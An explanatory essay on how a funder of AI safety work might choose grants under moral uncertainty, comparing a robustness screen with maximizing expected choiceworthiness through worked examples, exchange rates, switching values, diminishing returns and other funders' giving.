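# The expected value lost by restricting AI safety work to morally robust interventions

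## Choosing AI safety work when moral views disagree

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Suppose a funder in this field has two good grant applications but money for only one. One team wants to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. The other wants to design safeguards that would stop AI systems from causing vast suffering if things went badly wrong. The funder considers several moral views and finds that the safeguards are worth funding on all of them. The extinction-risk grant is far more valuable than the safeguards on one view, but harmful on another.

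The disagreement over whether preventing human extinction could be a harm comes from two old questions in ethics: whether it matters that happy people come to exist in the future, and how much happiness it takes to make up for severe suffering.

### Three moral views

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, including the welfare of people who will exist only if somebody acts to bring them about. On this view, the loss from extinction includes every later generation as well as the people it kills. Humanity could last for a very long time, so those generations may contain far more people than are alive now. If their lives would be good on the whole, even a small cut in the chance of extinction is very valuable. Someone who accepts the total view but expects the future to hold more misery than happiness should reach the opposite conclusion.

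A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. On some versions, it takes a great deal of happiness to outweigh a little suffering, and on others, no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. People who hold such views worry most about risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, takes these to be scenarios with severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history, and includes futures that also contain many fortunate lives. So a future in which a huge population is mostly very happy but a small part of it is in agony could be very good on the total view and a disaster on a suffering-focused one.

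Knutsson lists the large-scale settlement of space and the ability to create vast numbers of new beings among the things that make s-risks more likely. Neither can happen unless some technological civilization survives. A grant that keeps humanity alive therefore also keeps possible the futures that a suffering-focused funder most fears, and on this view the grant is harmful if that effect is larger than the good it does. The balance is hard to judge for AI because a system that wiped out humanity might settle space itself and create suffering there, in which case stopping it would prevent suffering too.

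The existing-people view counts benefits to people who exist anyway and gives no weight to creating happy new people. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive. But the loss of future generations doesn't count, so the stakes are far smaller than on the total view, and any losses a safety measure imposes on people alive today matter much more.

That loss can be large when the measure works by holding AI back. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers how superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than any human, would affect people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing. In the paper's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old,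 which gives them about 1,400 years. If launching the system at once carries a probability *x* of killing everybody, life expectancy after the decision to launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below about 97%. In this model, work that permanently blocked superintelligence would lower the life expectancy of existing people even if it removed a 90% chance of extinction.

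The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 remaining years to only 60, the same calculation would put the threshold at one in three. The model also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, a delay is often best if the starting risk is high, though usually one of less than ten years. Bostrom also notes that if possible future generations count, even very long delays can be best in theory, provided they lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. A campaign to delay superintelligence by fifty years could therefore be very good on the total view but bad on the existing-people view.

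In cases like these, the views disagree about whether an intervention is good at all, so a funder who acts on a mistaken view can pay for something that makes the world worse. If the views disagreed only about how good the intervention was, the funder would at worst pick the smaller of two goods.

### Being unsure which view is right

Even after careful thought, a funder may not know which moral view is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and it can remain even when the facts are settled. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in each case, but she does not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers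 are.

Another of their examples is closer to the funder's problem. A government is considering a carbon tax that would leave people alive now somewhat worse off and future people better off by a larger amount. Its members agree on these effects but do not know how to weigh future people against present people, so they do not know whether to bring in the tax.

The funder is also unsure about facts, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction and how much a grant would reduce that likelihood. Better forecasts would help with those questions, but they would not show whether the happiness of people who may never be born counts for anything. A funder can't easily avoid this moral uncertainty by being confident in one view. MacAskill and colleagues argue that most people should be less sure of their moral views than they are, because ethics is difficult and thoughtful people disagree about it.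 They add that people are generally overconfident. In psychological studies, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* shows how credences affect a choice through the case of Jill, a physician who has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without completely curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill has a credence of 50% that B is the cure and 50% that C is. If a complete cure scores 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, drug A is worth 90 for certain, while B and C are each worth an average of 0. Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

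People can also have credences in moral views. A funder might give 60% to the total view, 25% to a suffering-focused view and 15% to the existing-people view. These numbers are rough, and a range would often reflect the funder's confidence more accurately than a single figure.

Besides its credence in each moral view, the funder needs to know each option's choiceworthiness, which means how strong the reasons for that option are according to a given view. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a second medical case. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan is certain that she should add up welfare, but she gives 50% credence to the view that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and 50% to the view that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving Anne the whole vial would bring her welfare to 50, while giving it to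 Charlotte would bring hers to 100. Splitting the drug would bring each patient's welfare to 49.

| Option | Choiceworthiness if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Choiceworthiness if it counts fully | Average at 50% credence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is nearly the best option on both views, though the best on neither, and it has the highest average value. The calculation is based on the assumption that a point of Anne's welfare matters equally on both views, which is natural here because they differ only about chimpanzees.

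The case also shows why it can be unwise to follow only the most likely moral view. If Susan did so and her credence that chimpanzees count were just under 50%, she would give the whole vial to Anne and let Charlotte die, to gain a single point of welfare on the view she finds slightly more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which an act slightly benefits one human but massively harms animals that have a 49% chance of mattering morally. The stakes under each view seem to matter as well as its probability.

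Some philosophers reject the whole approach and hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, however uncertain people are about them. Many others find this hard to accept because people have to act now and have only their uncertain beliefs to guide them.

### Requiring agreement, or weighing the views

A cautious funder could support only interventions that are better, on every moral view under consideration, than leaving the money unspent. This rule is a robustness screen, and an intervention that passes it is robust. The safeguards pass. The extinction grant fails because it is contested, meaning it is better than leaving the money unspent according to some of the views and worse according to others.

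Knutsson recommends something close to this for work against extinction, saying that such measures should generally also reduce, or at least not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The argument starts from the ethics of imposing risks rather than from uncertainty between moral theories. It holds that a larger benefit to others is not enough to justify exposing someone to a risk of extreme suffering without consent. Knutsson compares driving fast to get an injured person to hospital with driving just as fast to give somebody a little more pleasure. The danger to pedestrians is the same, but only the emergency seems to justify it.

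The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on the worst outcomes AI could bring about, appeals explicitly to moral uncertainty in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. The guide calls reducing s-risks "an especially robust altruistic cause" because preventing intense suffering has high priority on many moral views. It also acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which limits the value of preventing them for anyone who expects the long-run future to be very good. But few people work on s-risks, so extra effort may go further there. A funder who mostly believes the total view could still find that reducing s-risks has much less expected value than preventing extinction.

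The alternative, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), is to weigh the views against one another. The funder multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each view by their credence in that view, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. The last column of Susan's table is an example. Harm on one view still counts against an option, but enough value on the other views can outweigh it.

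The two approaches can lead to very different decisions. Suppose a funder has 95% credence in the total view and 5% in a suffering-focused view on which the extinction grant does slight harm. As long as the suffering-focused view is under consideration, the screen removes the grant, regardless of how unlikely the funder thinks that view is, how slight the harm is, or how enormous the value is on the total view. Under MEC all three matter, and the funder may well make the grant.

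Caution does not always require giving something up. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally and is unsure whether animal welfare matters. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so she can avoid a possible wrong without losing anything. The funder can also avoid a possible harm by turning down the extinction grant, but if the total view is correct, doing so forgoes something of very great value.

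Averaging across moral views raises a problem that did not arise for Susan, because the funder needs an exchange rate between the views. For example, someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing might be able to save five people by killing one. They would need to know how four extra deaths on the first view compare with one forbidden killing on the second. No view supplies that rate, because, as MacAskill and colleagues explain, doubling all the numbers that represent how choiceworthy options are on a view leaves its rankings unchanged.

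Philosophers have proposed ways to set an exchange rate between moral theories, but all of them are disputed. Screening for morally robust interventions does not require such a rate, because the funder only needs to know whether an intervention is better or worse than nothing on each view. The screen therefore appeals to people who doubt that value can be compared across moral theories.

The remaining questions are how much value a funder gives up by supporting only work that passes the screen, and whether the missing exchange rate, or anything else, justifies that loss.

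## What a robustness screen tests, and how it differs from maximizing

A robustness screen compares each option with a baseline, which is what the funder would otherwise do. In the examples so far, the baseline is leaving the money unspent. For each moral view, the funder takes the option's choiceworthiness and subtracts the baseline's choiceworthiness on the same view. The option passes if the result is at least zero on every view the funder finds credible enough to count. In symbols, option *A* passes against baseline *b* if

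*Cᵢ*(*A*) − *Cᵢ*(*b*) ≥ 0 for every view *i* with *pᵢ* ≥ *f*

Here *Cᵢ*(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of *A* on view *i*, *pᵢ* is the funder's credence in that view, and *f* is a credence floor, below which a view doesn't count.

A stricter screen would require an improvement on every view, but that can rule out harmless choices. If Jane is choosing between foie gras and risotto, with foie gras as the baseline, the risotto is better on one view and equally good on the other, so it would fail the stricter screen.

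When an option's effects are uncertain, its choiceworthiness on a view is an average over the possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. A grant with a small chance of doing harm can therefore pass the screen if its expected benefit outweighs its expected harm on every view.

Economists have studied a similar rule for uncertainty about facts. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops the usual assumption that people can rank any two options. In this theory, a person may have several probability estimates for the same event, and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on all of them. Bewley's "inertia assumption" is that people leave the status quo only for an option they prefer to it. The robustness screen applies much the same rule to moral views instead of probability estimates.

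### Which views count

How many options pass the screen depends on which views can block an option. Suppose a funder is considering four grants. The invented numbers below give each grant's choiceworthiness under each view, relative to leaving the money unspent. The funder's credence in each view is in brackets.

| Grant | Total view (60%) | Suffering-focused view (25%) | Existing-people view (15%) |
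|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against vast suffering | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| A smaller version of the safeguards | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Work against extinction | 100 | −4 | 5 |
| A campaign for a long delay | 40 | 1 | −10 |

If all three views count, only the two safeguards grants pass. With a credence floor of 20%, the existing-people view drops out and the delay campaign passes too. The extinction grant still fails because of the suffering-focused view.

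Strict unanimity would have no credence floor, so any view with a credence above zero could block a grant, which would rule out almost everything. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, discusses a principle called regularity, on which only logical truths and falsehoods should get a credence of exactly one or zero. Anyone who accepts it must give some credence even to the claim that torturing babies for fun is always obligatory. Tarsney adds that such a credence can be so close to zero that the claim isn't worth considering in practice. But under strict unanimity, someone with even a tiny credence in the view that suffering is good could not fund the safeguards, and would have to leave the money unspent.

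A floor solves that problem but makes the result depend on how the funder divides up the views. Suppose the 25% credence in a suffering-focused view consists of 13% in a version on which great happiness can outweigh severe suffering and 12% in a version on which it can't. If the funder lists the two versions separately, both fall below the 20% floor and the extinction grant passes, even though the funder is just as worried about suffering as before.

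A supermajority rule avoids this by adding up the credence of all the views on which an option is at least as good as the baseline. The extinction grant gets 75% and the delay campaign 85%, so both pass a 70% threshold, but only the delay campaign and the safeguards pass an 80% threshold. Splitting a view into versions with the same verdict doesn't change these sums. But the rule ignores how bad an option is on the remaining views. If the extinction grant scored −4,000 on the suffering-focused view instead of −4, it would still get 75%.

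Supermajority rules can also permit a series of swaps that leaves someone with an option that is worse on every view. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally between three theories. She swaps option A for B, then B for C, then C for a fourth option, A′. Each swap is an improvement on two of the three theories, which together have at least 66% of her credence, but A′ is worse than A on all three. MacAskill and Ord use the case against always choosing the option most likely to be right, but a 65% supermajority rule would permit the same swaps if each new choice became the next baseline. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, notes that supermajority rules produce the same paradoxes as majority rule, only less often. Requiring every view to agree prevents this outcome, because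 if no swap is worse on any view, the last option can't be worse than the first on any view.

### Screening and dominance

One option dominates another if it is better on some views and worse on none. When all views are counted, an option that passes the screen either dominates the baseline or equals it on every view. The screen therefore tests for dominance only against the baseline, and it doesn't show how the other options compare with one another.

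Both safeguards grants pass the screen, for example, even though the full version is better than the smaller one on every view. The extinction grant fails, even though it is the best of the four on the total view and the existing-people view, so no other grant in the table dominates it. A funder who discarded only dominated options would drop the smaller safeguards grant and keep the extinction grant.

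MacAskill and colleagues treat dominance as a basic requirement, meaning that a morally conscientious person should prefer an option that is better than another on some views and equally good on the rest. The funder can apply this requirement after the screen. The two steps never conflict, because any option that dominates a passing option also passes.

Both steps may still leave the funder with more than one option. Suppose a fifth grant scores 9 on the total view, 3 on the suffering-focused view and 2 on the existing-people view. It passes the screen, and neither it nor the full safeguards grant dominates the other. Weighing its three extra points on the total view against its five fewer on the suffering-focused view requires an exchange rate between the views. A funder who adopted the screen to avoid comparing value across theories would need another way to choose, such as following the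 view they find most credible or splitting the money.

### The case for maximizing

Under MEC, the funder ranks every option by its expected choiceworthiness:

*EC*(*A*) = *p*₁*C*₁(*A*) + *p*₂*C*₂(*A*) + … + *pₙCₙ*(*A*)

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) illustrates the formula with a lottery winner who wants to give away much of the prize. The winner has 40% credence in an impartial view on which a gift to the charity Malaria Consortium is worth 1,000 and a gift to close relatives is worth 10. They have 60% credence in a view that gives special weight to family, on which the gift to the charity is worth 40 and the gift to relatives is worth 60. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and that of giving to relatives is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The winner should therefore give to the charity,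 even though they think the family view is more likely.

If the winner had planned to give the money to relatives and used that as the baseline, the charity would fail the screen. It is 20 points worse on the family view, and under the screen the 990-point gain on the impartial view cannot offset that loss.

MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC partly by showing what goes wrong without it. The simplest alternative, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever moral theory has the highest credence, regardless of the stakes. Under this rule, the lottery winner would give to relatives even if the charity were worth a million on the impartial view. Makins compares sensitivity to stakes with wearing a seatbelt, which is justified because a crash would be so bad, even though it is unlikely.

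What My Favourite Theory recommends also depends on how people count theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30% credence. The theory that forbids killing now has the highest credence, so under My Favourite Theory she should refrain, although both versions of utilitarianism still favour the killing. Under MEC, the split makes no difference if both versions assign the same values to her options, because their combined credence is still 60%.

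Gustafsson and the philosopher Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, and proposed treating two theories as one only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves people with very little credence in any single theory. Their example is Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her 98% is split evenly among 98 slightly different versions, at 1% each. Under My Favourite Theory, she should then follow utilitarianism, because it has the most credence of any single theory, even when doing so is wrong on all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

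Gustafsson rejects this objection but has since given up My Favourite Theory for another reason. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%, but they don't yet know which. They will then choose between an option worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, they should reject the compromise whichever theory the paper supports. But whichever theory is correct, the paper has a 60% chance of supporting it, so always rejecting the compromise is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while always taking it is worth 4. Rejecting the compromise is therefore worse on both theories. This comparison needs no exchange rate between the theories, because each calculation uses only one theory's values.

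A robustness screen can cause the same loss. If the baseline in each situation is rejecting the compromise, the compromise fails the screen both times, because it is one point worse on the theory the paper supports.

The positive argument for MEC is that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other uncertainty. People commonly use expected value when they are uncertain about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to switch methods when the uncertainty is moral. They argue that this holds even though basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who doesn't know it could sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7.

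They add that people may not know which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone may doubt whether a chicken is a person in the morally important sense without knowing whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if they had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

A funder who screens moral views but averages over facts is in an odd position, because they may treat two equally likely worries about the same grant differently. They may suspect that preventing extinction would do harm because the future could contain more misery than happiness, which is partly a question of fact, or because suffering deserves much more weight than happiness, which is a moral question. If they give the factual worry 10% credence, it goes into an average and may be outweighed, but a moral worry with the same credence blocks the grant if the minimum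 credence for counting in the screen is below 10%.

MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC in this form only where the funder has definite credences, the theories measure how much better one option is than another, and those differences are comparable across theories. They also accept that if people should be averse to risk when the facts are uncertain, they should be equally averse to it under moral uncertainty. Makins points out that sensitivity to stakes has a drawback called swamping, in which a theory that someone considers almost certainly false can still determine what they do if its stakes are large enough.

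### The rules applied to Susan

Susan's case shows how much the rules can differ. On the view that only humans count, treating only Anne is worth 50, splitting the drug is worth 49, and treating only Charlotte, a chimpanzee, is worth 0. On the view that chimpanzees count fully, which Susan finds equally likely, the values are 50, 98 and 100.

Two other rules are easy to confuse with the screen. Maximin means choosing the option whose lowest value on any view is highest. The lowest values are 50 for treating Anne alone, 49 for the split and 0 for treating Charlotte alone, so Susan gives the whole drug to Anne. Minimax regret means measuring how far each option falls short of the best option on each view, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 50 for treating either patient alone and only 2 for the split, so Susan splits the drug.

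Both rules compare the sizes of values across views. Dividing every value on the view that chimpanzees count by 100 gives 0.5, 0.98 and 1. This preserves that view's ranking of the options and the relative gaps between them, but it changes some of Susan's choices.

| Rule | Susan's choice with the original numbers | Her choice after the division by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Split the drug | All to Anne |
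| Maximin | All to Anne | Split the drug |
| Minimax regret | Split the drug | All to Anne |
| My Favourite Theory | All to Anne or all to Charlotte | All to Anne or all to Charlotte |
| Screen, with no treatment as the baseline | All three options pass | All three options pass |

Susan has a reason to use the original numbers, but a funder comparing less closely related theories may not. The essay *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* argues that methods for handling this kind of uncertainty give profoundly different recommendations, even with the same beliefs and facts. Susan's three choices under MEC, maximin and My Favourite Theory are an example.

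The screen gives the same result in both columns because dividing by 100 can't turn a gain into a loss. It requires each view's zero point, which is where the view ranks the baseline, but not the size of its unit. It even works for theories that only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a theory that ranks murder as worse than lying but doesn't specify whether the gap between them is larger than the gap between lying and telling the truth. Such a theory can't be included in an average, but we can still check whether it ranks an option at or above the baseline.

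Welfare economists have considered a similar combination of rankings and a zero point. *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (2001) starts from Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Adding a zero line to each person's ranking, without comparing levels or units of welfare between people, opens some limited ways around the theorem.

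### Whether the split passes depends on the baseline

Both patients will die without the drug. If the baseline is no treatment, splitting the vial gains 49 on the human-only view and 98 on the view that chimpanzees count, so it passes the screen. Treating Anne alone also passes. Treating Charlotte alone has a value of zero on the human-only view, so it passes only because the screen accepts zero.

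If the hospital's standing rule is to give scarce drugs to human patients, and Susan takes that as her baseline, the split fails because it is one point worse than treating Anne alone on the human-only view. Each cell in the table below shows the gain or loss first on the human-only view and then if chimpanzees count fully.

| Baseline | All to Anne | Split the drug | All to Charlotte |
|---|---|---|---|
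| No treatment | +50, +50: passes | +49, +98: passes | 0, +100: passes |
| All to Anne | Baseline | −1, +48: fails | −50, +50: fails |
| Split the drug | +1, −48: fails | Baseline | −49, +2: fails |
| All to Charlotte | +50, −50: fails | +49, −2: fails | Baseline |

Whichever of the three treatments is the baseline, both alternatives fail the screen, because none of the three dominates another. Susan therefore has to stay with whatever she started from. She would be even worse off if she read the screen as requiring the best option on every view, because no option would pass, not even the split, which MacAskill and colleagues think she should choose.

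Under MEC, changing the baseline subtracts the same amount from every option's expected choiceworthiness, so the ranking stays the same and Susan splits the drug in all four rows.

Leaving the money unspent is one reasonable baseline for the funder choosing between the four grants, but there are others. Suppose a second funder with the same credences has paid for the extinction grant for years and takes continuing it as the baseline. Ending the grant or moving its money to the safeguards would be worse than continuing it on both the total view and the existing-people view, so both changes fail the screen. The screen therefore prevents the first funder from starting the grant and the second from stopping it, although they agree about its effects and about how likely each moral view is to be correct.

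A defender of the screen could justify treating unspent money as the right baseline for both by arguing that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. But that moral claim is itself disputed, and it is false on a total view that judges actions only by their consequences.

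## How to measure the value given up

A funder loses value by applying a robustness screen only when the best option fails it. The loss is the value of that option minus the value of whatever the funder supports instead. In the table of four grants, the extinction grant is worth 100 on the total view. If the funder screens it out and pays for the safeguards, which are worth 6 on the same view, the loss is 94.

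The forgone value is the value of the best available option minus the value of the best option the screen allows. Planners in business and engineering face a similar loss. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) discusses methods for optimizing with uncertain data, in which a planner accepts a worse result on the expected figures so that the plan still works if the figures turn out differently. The planner's goal stays the same, so one unit is enough to express the loss, but a morally uncertain funder has a different unit for each moral view.

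The rest of this calculation is easier with two options and two views. Suppose a contested intervention, C, and a robust intervention, R, cost the same, and the baseline is leaving the money unspent. The numbers are illustrative, and each column uses its own view's units.

| Option | Favoured view (credence 0.9) | Objecting view (credence 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| C | +100 | −10 |
| R | +5 | +5 |

C fails the screen because of the −10, so a funder who applies the screen chooses R.

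### Two measures of the loss

The first measure is the value lost if the favoured view is correct, in that view's own units. Here it is 100 − 5 = 95. Even someone who thinks value can't be compared across moral theories can accept this figure, because it uses only one theory's numbers.

If the objecting view is correct, choosing R instead of C avoids 10 units of harm and does 5 units of good, a gain of 15 units. The funder can't simply subtract this 15 from the 95. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, gives a similar warning about its Portfolio Builder, a 2024 tool that scores a set of donations under several theories of how to handle risk. One set scores 30 million under one theory and 18 million under another, but the two scores share no common scale, so the set isn't 1.7 times better under the first theory.

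The second measure, forgone expected choiceworthiness, does combine the two views. It requires an exchange rate, *k*, which is how many units of the favoured view's value one unit of the objecting view's value counts for. If *p* is the credence in the favoured view, the advantage of C over R is

*p* × 95 − (1 − *p*) × *k* × 15

With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 1, C has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89, and R has 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. The funder therefore loses 84 in expected choiceworthiness by applying the screen.

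An exchange rate of 1 isn't neutral, because each view's units are arbitrary. If someone multiplied all the objecting view's numbers by ten, *k* would have to fall to 0.1 to express the same comparison.

Unlike the screen, the loss depends on the size of each view's unit but not on its zero point, because moving the zero point changes C and R by the same amount.

Both measures assume that the funder picks the best option that passes. The loss can be larger if several options pass and the funder divides the money among them in some other way, such as evenly.

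### Where the loss disappears

The funder may have no idea what *k* should be, but they can work out how large it would have to be for C and R to come out equal:

0.9 × 95 = 0.1 × *k* × 15

The left side is 85.5 and the right side is 1.5*k*, so they are equal when *k* = 57. Below 57, C is the better choice and the value given up by using the screen is 85.5 − 1.5*k*. Above 57, R is the best option available, so a funder who maximizes expected choiceworthiness would also choose it and the screen gives up no value.

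The figure of 57 depends on the units, but the result can be stated without them. The funder thinks the favoured view is nine times as likely, so to break even, the choice between C and R has to matter nine times as much on the objecting view. At that point, the 15 units at stake on the objecting view count for 15 × 57 = 855 units of the favoured view's value, which is nine times the 95 at stake on the favoured view.

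C still has positive expected value until *k* reaches 90. Between 57 and 90, C is better than leaving the money unspent but worse than R, so a funder who only checked whether C did more good than harm on average would wrongly fund C.

Governments use the same method for effects that are hard to price. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, calls the break-even figure a switching value. If a benefit has no market price, officials can calculate how much it would have to be worth for the project to break even, then explain whether past evidence makes that value likely. A funder can calculate a switching value for *k*, but judging whether it is likely is harder, because there is no past evidence of how much one moral theory's units are worth in another's.

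The range of defensible rates can be very wide. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which Harry can eat chicken, a vegetarian meal or nothing. On a view they call Ordinary Morality, animal welfare has a ten-thousandth of the weight of human welfare. The chicken is then worth 99 and the vegetarian meal 10. On the other view, animals count equally with humans. Eating nothing is worth zero on both views. If it is the baseline, the vegetarian meal passes a screen and the chicken fails.

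There are two ways to put the two views on a common scale. One is to raise the weight of animals to the human level, which makes the chicken worth −9,900 and the vegetarian meal 10 on the second view. The other is to lower the weight of humans to the animal level, which divides those values by 10,000, giving −0.99 and 0.001. Harry should choose the vegetarian meal if his credence that animals count equally is above about 0.9% on the first scale, or above about 98.9% on the second. MacAskill and colleagues regard both scales as legitimate.

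A very large *k* leads to swamping, where a view that the funder thinks very unlikely determines the choice. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), a rescue robot using MEC follows a deontological theory (one based on duties and prohibitions). It does so despite giving the theory very little credence, because the theory's numbers are far larger than utilitarianism's.

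The funder can also hold *k* at 1 and ask how low their credence in the favoured view would have to be before R became the better choice:

*p* × 95 = (1 − *p*) × 15

This gives *p* = 15/110, or about 0.14. So at this exchange rate, a funder who thinks the favoured view is probably wrong should still choose C if they give that view more than about a 14% chance of being right. The break-even credence rises quickly with *k*.

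| Exchange rate *k* | Loss from the screen at a credence of 0.9 | Break-even credence in the favoured view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.35 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 84 | 14% |
| 10 | 70.5 | 61% |
| 57 | 0 | 90% |
| 100 | 0 | 94% |

### Better substitutes

The loss also depends on R, and R might be much better than +5. Suppose a research team finds a robust project worth +60 on the favoured view and +5 on the objecting view. The loss on the favoured view falls from 95 to 40. At *k* = 1, the loss in expected choiceworthiness falls from 84 to 34.5, and the break-even exchange rate from 57 to 24. If the team found a robust project worth more than 100 on the favoured view, the screen would cause no loss at any exchange rate.

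If R were instead worth +5 on the favoured view and +50 on the objecting view, the loss at *k* = 1 would still be 79.5, because the funder gives the objecting view so little credence. But the break-even exchange rate would fall to about 14, so the case for C would depend much more on *k* being small.

Sometimes the best substitute is a modified version of C. If the funder could remove the part of C that does harm on the objecting view, leaving a project worth +80 on the favoured view and +1 on the objecting view, the loss on the favoured view would be only 20. A funder who compares C only with the robust projects already on offer can therefore overestimate the value lost to the screen. If there were no robust project, the money would stay unspent and the loss would be the full 100.

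### Diminishing returns

The value of a grant also depends on how much money the field already has, because funders tend to pay for the best projects first. The Portfolio Builder models this with curves in which a single number sets how fast returns fall. Under logarithmic returns, a common choice, doubling the money in a field halves the value of the next dollar.

Suppose that this is true of C's field, that the harm on the objecting view shrinks at the same rate as the benefit, and that R stays the same. The table shows what happens to the next grant as the field grows.

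| Money in C's field | Value of C on each view | Loss on the favoured view | Loss in expected choiceworthiness at *k* = 1 | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current amount | +100, −10 | 95 | 84 | 57 |
| Twice as much | +50, −5 | 45 | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| Ten times as much | +10, −1 | 5 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Twenty times as much | +5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harm might not shrink at the same rate. If it stayed at −10 while the field doubled, the loss at *k* = 1 would be only slightly lower (39 instead of 39.5), but the break-even exchange rate would fall to 27.

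How fast a funder's returns fall depends partly on its size. Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, considers a foundation with $15 billion to spend on niche problems such as reducing risks to the long-run future. The foundation would multiply funding in those fields by two to five, and its last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as its first. A donor who spread $15 million over several years would increase that funding by less than 1%, so the donor's returns would fall much more slowly.

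A funder who spends enough to affect returns can include that effect in the calculation. For its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in 2026, Rethink Priorities allocates a budget in steps of $2 million and lowers each recipient's score as its returns diminish. A funder could run a similar model twice, first with every option and then with only those that pass the screen. The difference between the two totals would be the value lost across the whole budget.

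### Other funders

Money from other funders pushes C further along its curve. It can also reduce the loss more directly, because a funder who chooses R may not be giving up C at all if someone else would pay for it anyway.

Charity evaluators already adjust for what other funders would otherwise have done. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the example of a charity whose programme saves 1,000 lives but also leads a government to spend $5,000 that would otherwise have saved 250 lives. GiveWell credits the charity with 750 lives saved. It also estimates the chance that another funder would have paid for a programme if GiveWell hadn't. It uses a single best guess, such as 20%, for decisions, but publishes a range alongside it because the estimate is so uncertain.

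Suppose there is an 80% chance that another funder would pay for C, and that this funder's money would otherwise do nothing. A grant to C then adds only 0.2 × 100 = 20 on the favoured view and −2 on the objecting view. The loss from choosing R falls to 15 on the favoured view, and to 12.8 in expected choiceworthiness at *k* = 1.

The loss is much larger if the other funder has a good alternative use for the money. If they would otherwise support a second contested project, worth +60 and −6, then a grant to C has an 80% chance of freeing their money for that project. The grant's value on the favoured view is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68, and the loss from choosing R is 63. The funder also has to consider whether someone else would pay for R. If both C and R had an 80% chance of being paid for by someone whose money would otherwise do nothing, their values on the favoured view would be 20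 and 1, and the loss would be 19 instead of 15.

AI safety now has many other funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A fund at the bottom of the list expects to give $4 million, or about 0.2% of the total. These totals don't separate contested work from robust work, so they can't show how well funded any particular version of C is.

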